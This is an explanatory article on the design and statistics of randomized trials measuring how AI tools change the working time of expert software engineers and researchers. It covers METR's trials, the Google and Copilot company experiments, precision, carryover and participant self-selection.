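# Design choices in randomized trials of AI assistance for expert engineers and researchers

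## What do trials of AI assistance for experts measure?

A randomized trial of AI assistance is an experiment in which chance decides when skilled people, mostly software engineers and researchers, may use AI tools in their work. The organisers then compare the work done with and without the tools to estimate the *uplift*, the change that AI assistance causes in a person's performance. Most of these trials measure performance by working time.

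The tools have changed a lot since the first trials. GitHub Copilot, which became generally available in 2022, suggested code as a programmer typed. Later tools answer questions in a chat window, and many current ones are agents, which take an instruction, then edit, run and test code on their own.

Published results range from a saving of more than half the working time to a loss of 19%. The studies also measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and counted 187 distinct markers of productivity or something close to it. A single study typically uses five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not yet support any simple claim across contexts.

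### Why chance has to decide

Comparing the tasks a team did with AI to the tasks it did without AI mixes up the tool's effect with people's reasons for using it. Developers tend to use AI where they expect it to help, such as on a routine bug, and to keep the tangled problems for themselves. The AI tasks would then look quick even if the tool were useless. The bias can also run the other way, if people turn to AI only once they are stuck. In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes the same complaint about data from everyday AI use, which it describes as plentiful and fairly cheap but often hard to reason about.

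Random assignment makes the decision to allow AI independent of the task. Easy and hard tasks, and good and bad days, are then split roughly equally between the two groups. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and a statistician can calculate its likely size.

The *treatment* is what is assigned at random, and the *comparison condition* is what the other tasks or people get instead. In most trials of AI assistance, the two conditions are *AI-allowed* and *AI-disallowed*. Participants in the AI-allowed condition may use AI but don't have to. The difference in outcomes between the two conditions is therefore the *effect of access*, which counts every task assigned to AI-allowed, including those where the participant didn't use AI.

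A trial can compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older model, but the trial did not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

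### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The participants were 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. They had worked on their own projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

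Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each item to AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. One item was a bug in a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The item was assigned to AI-disallowed, and the fix took 24 minutes.

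We can't know how long that developer would have taken to fix the same bug with AI, because no one can fix a bug for the first time twice. Measuring any causal effect involves this problem, and a trial addresses it by averaging over many tasks. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, based on a regression that adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

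Both the developers and outside experts had expected the opposite. The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and in machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The gap between these estimates and the measured times is the best argument for timing people instead of asking them how much time AI saves, although it comes from one small group of developers, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before.

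The 19% is an *estimate*, a best guess at an average effect from a limited number of tasks. A different random assignment of those tasks would have given a somewhat different figure, and a *confidence interval* expresses the size of this uncertainty. METR (2026), in an update on this trial and its successor, gives the interval as +2% to +39%. If someone repeated the trial many times and built a 95% interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. So the data fit a slowdown too small to notice or one twice as large as the headline figure, but they do not fit a large time saving well.

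The interval looks lopsided around 19% because Becker and colleagues calculated it on the logarithm of time, which treats effects as multiplying time rather than adding to it. The estimate of 1.19 is about 1.17 times the lower end, 1.02, and the upper end, 1.39, is about 1.17 times the estimate. The interval accounts only for chance. If the developers who joined were unusual, or if they kept poor records of their hours, the interval could be narrow and still be centered on the wrong number.

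The result is now out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. The models in the trial are several generations old, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not imply that later models would fail to help in the same setting. The central estimates from METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, suggest that AI saves time, though their intervals still include no effect. METR thinks these estimates understate the gain, because developers kept some of the work that suits AI best out of the trial. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged that newer models bring "material acceleration". The first trial is still the most useful one for thinking about method, because Becker and colleagues documented its design so fully.

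### The time ratio and its traps

A single number can carry the result of any trial that measures time:

$$\text{time ratio} = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}}$$

A ratio of 1.19 means 19% more time, and 0.80 means 20% less. Speed, the amount of work done per hour, changes by the reciprocal of the time ratio. At a ratio of 0.80, a person works at 1/0.80 = 1.25 times the old speed, so "20% less time" and "25% faster" describe the same result. METR's 1.19 corresponds to 0.84 times the old speed. The two percentages are close for small effects but differ widely for large ones. Taking 50% less time doubles the speed, and taking 90% less time multiplies it by ten.

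Reports often confuse reductions in time with increases in speed. In 2023 Peng and colleagues had developers write a simple web server in JavaScript, some with GitHub Copilot and some without. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time. That is a time ratio of 0.44 and a speed ratio of 2.26, so their output per hour was about 126% higher. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) gives the result as "55.8% faster", and *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls it a "55.8% productivity increase". A reader who takes "productivity increase" literally will calculate a time ratio of 1/1.558, or 0.64, and wrongly conclude that Copilot saved 36% of the time.

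METR's wording is also easy to misread. Becker and colleagues define their effect as the time ratio minus one, so a slowdown is positive and a saving is negative. They use "speedup" and "slowdown" for changes in time, which they concede in a footnote is "a mild abuse of language". As a result, the later update contains the phrase "a speedup of -18%". This means 18% less time, or a ratio of 0.82 (1.22 times the speed), but most readers would take a negative speedup for a slowdown.

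Averaging speeds across tasks can also mislead. If two tasks each take 60 minutes without AI, and with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 90, the total is two hours either way and the time ratio is 1. But the speeds with AI, relative to working without it, are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. A researcher could therefore truthfully report an average speed-up of a third even though AI saved no time overall. Becker and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they asked experts to predict time without AI divided by time with AI. They note that the inverse of an expert's answer may differ from the time ratio the expert would have predicted.

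### Three families of trial

METR ran a *task-level trial*, which randomized whether a participant could use AI on each of their tasks. Most other trials randomize people. Some, like Peng and colleagues' trial, give every participant the same *fixed task*, set by the researchers. Others randomize which employees at a company get a tool for their ordinary work. The largest example is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which pools three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A random subset of the 4,867 developers received an assistant that suggests code completions.

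| Family | What chance decides | Example | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tasks, randomized one by one | Whether a person may use AI on a given task | Becker and colleagues: 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% more time (ratio 1.19) |
| Fixed task, randomized people | Who has AI for a task the researchers set | Peng and colleagues: a web server in JavaScript | 55.8% less time (ratio 0.44) |
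| Tool access across a company's staff | Which employees get the tool | *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*: 4,867 developers | 26% more completed tasks |

The company result has a *standard error* of 10.3 percentage points. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Extending about two standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval, here roughly 6% to 46%. This interval is no narrower than METR's from 16 people, though the two trials measure different things.

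The last row of the table has no time ratio because the companies counted finished tasks, not hours. If people worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, 26% more tasks would mean a ratio of 1/1.26, or 0.79. Those are strong assumptions. Becker and colleagues object that developers with AI may simply cut the same work into more pieces, which would raise only the count. They also object that the fixed task, a basic web server, is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code on which the models were trained. The three headline results do not contradict one another, because the trials measured different things in different people. The fixed-task and company trials, which appeared first, also used older tools.

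### From coding time to the pace of AI research

If AI makes AI researchers faster, better AI may arrive sooner and speed them up again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the current evidence on this mixed and describes the uncertainty as an extreme planning problem for governments. In a pilot study it cites, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that six years of advances would soon happen in two, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%.

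A time ratio for coding is only the first link in that chain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who stresses that colleagues disagree with him, offers a simple model of the remaining links. In this model, a researcher's output depends on coding and on all other work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. Suppose coding took up a share $\beta$ of the researcher's time before AI. If AI makes coding $g$ times faster and speeds up nothing else, total output rises by a factor of $g^{\beta}$. Kwa takes $\beta$ to be about one half. A trial that found a time ratio of 0.5 would give $g = 2$, and the researcher's output would rise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

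AI progress also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress grows as the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55 if computing power is held constant. Halving the time that coding takes, which gives a researcher uplift of 1.41, would then speed up AI progress by a factor of about 1.21. Doubling the pace of progress would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which on the same assumptions means coding about 12 times faster.

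The estimated gain in research output depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work, which Kwa's more general formula treats as a parameter. If coding becomes twice as fast, the parameter hardly matters, since the researcher's output rises by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 across the range from fairly strong complements to close substitutes. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the factor varies from 2.2 to 5.7 across that range. Kwa therefore prefers to start from the amount of code people produce, which also reflects how they shift their hours. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa infers an uplift of about 2.8, almost regardless of the parameter.

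But AI can inflate line counts. Kwa notes that developers in METR's 2025 trial added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. His estimate falls to about 2 when he corrects for the middle of that range in a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than trivial code. A trial can supply that correction because it has a comparison condition, which a company's count of its own code lacks.

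A second gap is between speed and value. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates for the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. One likely reason is that people take on tasks that AI has made quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, which they would otherwise have skipped without much loss. A time ratio measures speed on a given set of tasks, so its relevance to research depends on whether those tasks were worth doing.

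The other evidence on AI research is weaker or harder to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a self-assessed uplift of about fourfold among Anthropic's researchers, which it says is probably too high. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This estimate comes much closer to the question that matters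 than any coding trial does. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot rework the estimate as they can the 19% figure from METR's 2025 trial, for which METR published the full data.

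## Should a trial randomize tasks or people?

METR randomized tasks in its early-2025 trial, while the three companies randomized people or teams. This largely explains why METR's 16 participants could yield about as precise a result as the companies' 4,867. Randomizing tasks provides far more information per participant, which matters when participants are scarce and cost $150 an hour. But each person then works both with and without AI, so work done with AI can affect later work done without it.

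### How much precision the choice is worth

Some people work faster than others, and some tasks are longer than others, which makes the effect of AI harder to measure. To show how much harder, this example uses a hypothetical trial in which 16 people do 15 tasks each, 240 in all. The trial measures each task by the natural logarithm of its working time, so a difference of 0.1 means roughly 10%. The standard deviation between people is 0.5, so someone one standard deviation slower than average takes about 1.65 times as long to do the same work. The standard deviation between one person's tasks is 0.7, which corresponds to a factor of two.

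If a coin decides task by task, about half of each person's tasks land in each condition. A slow developer is then slow in both, and the spread between people drops out when the analyst compares each person's tasks with one another. Only the spread between tasks is left:

$$SE = 0.7\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{120}+\tfrac{1}{120}} \approx 0.09$$

If chance instead gives eight people AI for all their tasks and eight people AI for none, two or three slow developers in one group can shift the whole comparison. Each person now contributes a single average, which varies both because people differ and because their 15 tasks differ:

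$$SE = \sqrt{\left(0.5^2+\tfrac{0.7^2}{15}\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}\right)} \approx 0.27$$

Giving these people more tasks barely reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited tasks per person, it would stay at 0.25 because each group would still have only eight people. To match the precision of the task-level trial, a person-level trial needs about 140 people, completing about 2,100 tasks in total.

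| What chance decides | People | Standard error (log time) | 95% interval if the estimated time ratio is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task | 16 | 0.09 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Each person | 16 | 0.27 | 0.48 to 1.35 |
| Each person | 140 | 0.09 | 0.67 to 0.96 |

With 16 people, then, the person-level trial couldn't distinguish a tool that halves working time from one that adds a third to it.

Real trials fit the example fairly well. METR's first trial had 16 people and 246 tasks, and its published interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. A Google trial described below had 96 engineers each do the same single task, and its standard error was 0.14. Google would have needed about 300 engineers to match METR's precision, even though differences between tasks added no noise to its trial.

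The example assumes that AI changes everyone's time by the same proportion, which favors task-level trials. If the effect varies between people, and the result is supposed to hold for other people too, the estimate's precision also depends on how many people take part. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 between people, the standard error of the task-level trial with 16 people rises from 0.09 to 0.12, and a person-level trial can match it with about 95 people instead of 140. Giving the same 16 people more tasks could not reduce the task-level standard error below 0.3/√16, or 0.075.

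Person-level trials can also recover some of the lost precision by timing everyone before the trial starts. If each of the 16 people first did 15 tasks without AI, and the analyst compared the change in each person's average, the standard error would fall from 0.27 to about 0.13. This takes twice the work and assumes that each person's underlying speed is stable between periods.

### METR's regression

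Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with a regression, a formula whose coefficients a computer chooses so that it fits the data as closely as possible:

$$\log T = a + b\cdot \text{AI} + d\cdot\log F + \text{error}$$

Here $T$ is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if not. $F$ is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The coefficient $b$ is the average difference in log time between the two conditions for tasks with the same forecast, and $e^b$ is the time ratio. METR's $b$ was about 0.17, which gives a ratio of 1.19.

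The formula includes the developers' forecast of how long each task would take because this reduces noise. Tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and the developers could predict fairly well which would take longer. On AI-disallowed tasks, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. If the correlation is similar on the log scale, the forecast accounts for about 35% of the variance, and including it improves precision as much as running about 50% more tasks.

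The developers had to make this forecast before the coin flip, so forecasts could differ between the two conditions only by chance. Suppose they had made it afterwards, and a task would take 60 minutes by hand but 48 with AI. A developer who knew that AI was allowed might forecast 48 minutes. The regression would then compare that task with AI-disallowed tasks also forecast at 48 minutes and find no effect of AI, because the forecast already included the time saved.

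By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. This gap is well within what coin flips produce ($p = 0.28$), but it explains part of why AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer in the raw averages. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to adjust for it gives 1.22. The remaining step down to 1.19 presumably comes from the log scale, on which a few very long tasks count for less.

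The 34% is a valid figure, but the adjusted one is likely to be nearer the truth because it corrects for a known piece of bad luck. Because adjustment gives an analyst some freedom to choose a convenient answer, Becker and colleagues also report the raw ratio and three other regressions: one with no forecast, one with the forecast for working with AI, and one with a separate baseline for each developer. All of them point to a slowdown.

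Turning $b$ into a ratio of average times also requires assuming that the errors have the same spread in both conditions. AI could easily violate this assumption by finishing some tasks almost immediately and adding hours to others. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7 without AI and 0.8 with it, the true ratio of average times is about 8% higher than $e^b$. A trial of agents should check whether the spread differs between conditions.

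### Which uncertainty the interval describes

The interval of +2% to +39% uses HC3 standard errors, which allow some tasks to be less predictable than others but treat each task as a separate piece of evidence. Tasks by the same developer may share a source of error, though, such as that developer's habit of underestimating. Clustered standard errors allow for this, and Becker and colleagues found that they gave similar intervals. A two-stage bootstrap gave somewhat wider ones. This method repeatedly draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks from each, and records how much the estimate varies.

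The HC3 interval mainly reflects uncertainty from the random assignment of tasks, while the bootstrap interval also accounts for which developers took part. METR prefers HC3 because it randomized tasks and did not draw its developers at random from a larger group. That reason is sound if the claim concerns these 16 people, but anyone applying the result to other maintainers of large projects should use the wider bootstrap interval. The difference could matter, because a standard error only about an eighth larger would make the interval include no effect.

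*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates what other studies of the same question might find with different participants and methods. If their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials, the average effect could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. Nearly all of that range comes from the assumed variation between trials, because a single trial contains no information about how trials differ. The estimate is still a reasonable warning against expecting other studies to find the same 19% slowdown.

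### When one task affects the next

*Carryover* is the effect of work done in one condition on later work done in the other. A developer who let an agent fix a bug on Monday may know less about that part of the code on Tuesday, when they are randomly assigned to work without AI. Or the agent's explanation of the bug may make Tuesday's work quicker.

Using AI on earlier tasks can affect later ones without distorting the result. As long as the order of the tasks doesn't depend on the random assignment, AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks have the same history on average, with AI allowed on about half of the earlier tasks. If poorer knowledge of the code slows all later work by 10%, both averages rise and their ratio stays the same. The result is distorted when earlier AI use affects later work more in one condition than in the other. For example, a task might take 60 minutes by hand and 48 with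 AI, a ratio of 0.80. If earlier reliance on AI raises the time by hand to 66 minutes and leaves the time with AI unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.73. AI would look more helpful only because the developer had become slower without it. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility for developers who use AI a great deal. If AI's explanations mainly help people with later unaided work, AI would instead look less helpful than it is.

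AI use can change what a person knows afterwards. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a person-level trial at Anthropic in which 52 engineers learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Half the engineers had a chat assistant that could see their code and produce a full solution on request. Then, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

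The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation ($p = 0.010$). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

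Results from outside engineering are mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems, provided some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, participants who had lost the AI solved 57%, against 74% for those who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped some weak participants solve enough to stay in. In a second experiment, they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

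By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with AI access did better on a later test. One study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI access increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Some of the advantage remained a week later. A review of such trials, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), describes a pattern that may reconcile the conflicting results. People who used AI for explanations tended to keep what they had learned, while people who had it produce the answer did not, although here too the participants chose how to use it.

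This is probably a small problem for METR's first trial. Its developers already knew their projects very well, and doing a two-hour task with AI can't have reduced that knowledge much. The Anthropic engineers, by contrast, were learning something from scratch, which is when AI can replace the most learning. The problem would be much larger in a task-level trial with newcomers to a codebase, or in one that ran for a year.

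Carryover is one form of *interference*, which occurs whenever the assignment of one task changes the time that another task takes. An agent may leave untidy code that someone has to clean up during the next task, or write a helper function that the next task can use. Tasks done at the same time can also interfere with each other. Becker and colleagues let developers work on several tasks at once, and in METR's second trial some developers worked on an unrelated task while waiting for an agent to finish. The usual analysis assumes that a task's time depends only on its own assignment, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). If this assumption fails, a task-level trial measures the effect of AI on one task for a person who uses AI on about half of the others, which may differ from the effect at a company that uses AI for everything.

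### Ben Recht's objections

The computer scientist Ben Recht's critique of METR's first trial, *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), centres on interference. He also dislikes calling the study a randomized controlled trial, because all 16 people received both treatments and so, in his view, there was no control group.

Recht's objection that the trial had no control group is his weakest. METR randomized tasks, so the controls are the 110 completed tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. An agricultural trial that fertilizes half of the plots on each of 16 farms also has a control group, even though every farm gets some fertilizer. But fertilizer can wash from one plot into the next, and Recht's main point is about this kind of interference. METR assigned tasks in batches, and the developers did them in whatever order they liked. People tire over a run of tasks and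 get better with a new tool after a few uses, so the time a task takes depends on more than whether AI was allowed for that task.

Fatigue that affects both conditions equally makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. It causes bias only if the order of tasks depends on their assignment. For instance, a developer might save the AI-disallowed tasks for the morning and do the AI-allowed ones when tired, which would make work with AI look slower than it is. No developer reported working that way, but Becker and colleagues didn't observe the developers' whole working day and say they can't rule it out. Their evidence on learning is stronger. Recht suggests that a developer would become faster with a new tool after eight uses, but the slowdown hardly changes when the analysis leaves out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks.

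Future trials can close most of this gap with little effort by telling developers whether a task allows AI only after they commit to starting it. The order in which they do tasks then can't depend on the assignment.

Recht also objects that the regression assumes the same proportional effect for everyone. But $b$ estimates the average effect on log time even when the effect varies, because the coin flip makes the two sets of tasks comparable. That average may hide large differences between developers. Becker and colleagues estimated that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but the individual estimates are too noisy to support strong conclusions. With the spread between tasks from the example above, 15 tasks by one person give a standard error of about 0.36, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a statistics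 exercise built on METR's data, Reinhart (2025) suggests a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate effect for each developer but pulls the noisiest estimates towards the average.

Recht says he would be happy only with a summary that gives the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition. That summary would have made the slowdown look larger, since the raw difference is 34%. He asked METR to release a file with the developer, condition and time for every task. METR's published file includes all of these and the forecasts.

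Recht's point about order still limits what the confidence interval can show, because the interval doesn't account for this kind of bias. But an ordering habit would have to be strong to produce the whole 19% slowdown, and even stronger to hide the 24% saving that the developers had forecast. Recht also accepts that the experts predicted their times badly and that people are far too optimistic about how much time the tools save.

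### Google's trial of 96 engineers

A trial that randomizes people avoids carryover between conditions, because nobody changes condition. Paradis, Grey and colleagues ran one at Google in the summer of 2024 (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They recruited 96 full-time engineers with at least a year at the company and trained all of them on three AI features in Google's code editor. They then assigned 48 to work with the features and 48 to work without them. The features completed code as the engineer typed, adapted pasted code to the code around it, and edited code in response to a written request.

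In the trial by Paradis and colleagues, every engineer did the same task. Starting from ten files with 474 lines of code, they built a service that records messages from an invented product, and finished when all the tests passed. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others 114, a difference of 16%. After adjusting for seniority, hours spent coding per day and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

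The adjustment, like METR's, corrects for a chance imbalance between the groups. In the AI group, 44% of people coded for at least five hours a day, against 28% in the other group, and such people finished sooner. The estimated time saving on the log scale is about 26% and statistically significant without the adjustment, but it is no longer significant with it. Such an imbalance matters more in a trial that randomizes people, because each person's speed counts entirely towards one condition.

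The best estimates from Google and METR have opposite signs, and their intervals barely overlap, with Google's upper end at +3% and METR's lower end at +2%. Randomizing people instead of tasks can't explain the difference, since neither choice favours AI by itself. A more likely reason is that the Google engineers were editing code they had never seen, while METR's developers knew theirs very well.

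### Three experiments in companies

The companies in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* ran their experiments to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards. The outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) per week, a rough count of completed tasks.

| Company | Developers | What chance decided | More completed tasks | Standard error (points) |
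|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Access for individuals or whole teams, for about eight months | 27.38% | 12.88 |
| Accenture | 320 | Access for individuals, for about five months | 17.94% | 18.72 |
| Anonymous company | 3,054 | Which teams got access first, within about six weeks | 54.03% | 42.63 |
| Pooled | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26.08% | 10.3 |

The pooled figure is an average that weights each experiment by one over its squared standard error, so more precise experiments count for more. Microsoft's experiment gets about 64% of the weight, Accenture's 30%, and the anonymous company's only 6%. The anonymous company had more developers than the other two together, but everybody there had access within weeks, which left little time to compare developers with and without the tool. The total of 4,867 developers is therefore a misleading measure of how much evidence there is.

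These experiments were also imprecise because a developer's weekly count of pull requests varies a lot and is zero in many weeks. At Microsoft, the average before the experiment was 0.86 a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Precision also suffered because fewer than half of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot had taken it up after almost six months. The 26% estimate is the effect of using the tool among developers who adopted it, and the effect of being offered it is a good deal smaller. The researchers compared each developer with that developer's own record from before the experiment, which improves precision just as timing everyone first does in the example above.

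Long experiments on a company's own staff can also be cut short. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. The researchers left that experiment out of the main result because they lacked data on who had used Copilot. With a cautious guess at the missing data, it shows 39% fewer completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the pooled estimate to 21%.

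Unlike METR's design, these experiments can detect effects that build up over months. If Copilot gradually erodes developers' skills, or developers gradually get better at using it, the change appears only in the group that has the tool. This is useful to a company deciding whether to buy Copilot for everyone. The data were too noisy to establish whether Copilot's effect grew over time.

### Teams and crossovers

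People in a trial can also affect one another. Developers on a team review each other's code and swap tips, so if half of them have an AI tool, the others may benefit from it or may have to review more code. Either way, comparing teammates no longer measures the tool's effect. Randomizing whole teams keeps this influence within one condition. Microsoft randomized 1,130 of its developers in teams of about six and the other 616 individually.

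Randomizing whole teams makes the estimate less precise, because teammates' results tend to be similar. If $m$ is the size of a team and $\rho$ the correlation between teammates' results, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With about six people to a team and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is about 1.5, so 1,130 developers give about as much precision as 740 independent ones. The analyst has to cluster the standard errors by team, as the company study did, or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

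In a *crossover* trial, each person works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. This removes differences between people from the comparison almost as well as a task-level trial does, and it suits work that doesn't divide into separate tasks. But carryover does the most damage in this design, because half the participants go straight from using AI to working without it, as Liu's participants did when the sidebar disappeared. Drug trials can reduce carryover by waiting for the first drug to leave the body, but a pause won't make engineers forget what they learned in the first period or teach them what they failed to learn. The anonymous company's staggered rollout avoids moving anyone from AI to no AI, but the comparison ends as soon as the last team has access.

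Randomizing tasks is the better way to measure how AI changes the time experienced people spend on their usual work, as long as the tasks are short and the people already know the code. Randomizing people makes more sense when the question is about learning or about months of use. Neither choice protects a trial from an unrepresentative mix of participants or tasks. For the 47 newly recruited developers in its second trial, METR estimated 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. That interval is narrower than the one around the first trial's 19% estimate, but METR distrusts the new result because of the mix of participants and tasks. METR expects that randomizing people would ease the problem with tasks but worsen the problem with participants, since those assigned to work without AI would have to do so for the entire trial.

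## Who joins such a trial, and which tasks do they hold back?

Random assignment balances only the tasks that people submit. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks that suit AI best, a fair comparison can still give a wrong estimate of how much AI changes their work as a whole. METR had both problems in its second trial.

### METR's second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that began in August 2025 and kept the basic design of METR's first. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 newcomers came from a wider range of projects, some small or young. The tasks covered 143 code repositories. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of its earlier rate.

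Agents such as Claude Code and Codex also spread among open-source developers during 2025, so giving up AI for half of their tasks meant giving up much more than it had in February.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

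The gap between returning and new developers is only about as big as its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 6% less time with AI, with an interval from about 16% less to 5% more.

The second trial alone can't rule out that AI had no effect, but its contrast with the first trial is clearer. The returning developers' time ratio of 0.82 is 0.69 times the earlier ratio of 1.19, and the interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.95 if the chance errors in the two trials are independent. Something probably changed during 2025. The obvious explanation is better tools, but the change could also reflect the absence of six of the original 16 developers from the later figure, or different kinds of task submitted by the ten who returned.

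In February 2026, METR announced that it didn't trust the estimates from a follow-up trial it had started six months earlier. It published the estimates and the data, but called the data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect on productivity, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* wrongly reports that METR tried to repeat its study in February and could not, because developers refused to take part.

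### What taking part costs a developer

Some developers turned down $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing. A growing share told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial was torn, wanting to provide new data but also saying "I really like using AI!"

Some simple arithmetic shows which tasks such a trial is likely to lose. Suppose a developer plans to do a task anyway, and would use AI if left alone. The developer expects it to take one hour by hand and $r$ hours with AI. If the developer submits the task, a coin flip decides between the two. The developer then works $(1+r)/2$ hours on average, all of them paid, but $(1-r)/2$ of those hours are extra work that AI would have saved. If the trial pays $w$ an hour and the developer values an hour of free time at $v$, submitting the task is worthwhile only if

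$$v < w\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Once a task has been randomly assigned to AI-disallowed, finishing it by hand is certain to take $1-r$ hours longer than using AI, and it earns one hour's pay. The developer gains by finishing it only if $v < w/(1-r)$. Otherwise, the developer does better to do the task with AI outside the trial, unpaid.

| Time ratio the developer expects | Submits at $150 an hour if free time is worth less than | Submits at $50 an hour if free time is worth less than | Finishes without AI at $50 an hour if free time is worth less than |
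|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $1,350 | $450 | $250 |
| 0.5 | $450 | $150 | $100 |
| 0.1 | $183 | $61 | $56 |

A developer who values an hour at $120 would have submitted all three of these tasks at the first trial's rate. At $50 an hour, the same developer holds back the task that AI speeds up tenfold. They still submit the one that AI speeds up twofold, but have no financial reason to finish it if it is randomly assigned to AI-disallowed.

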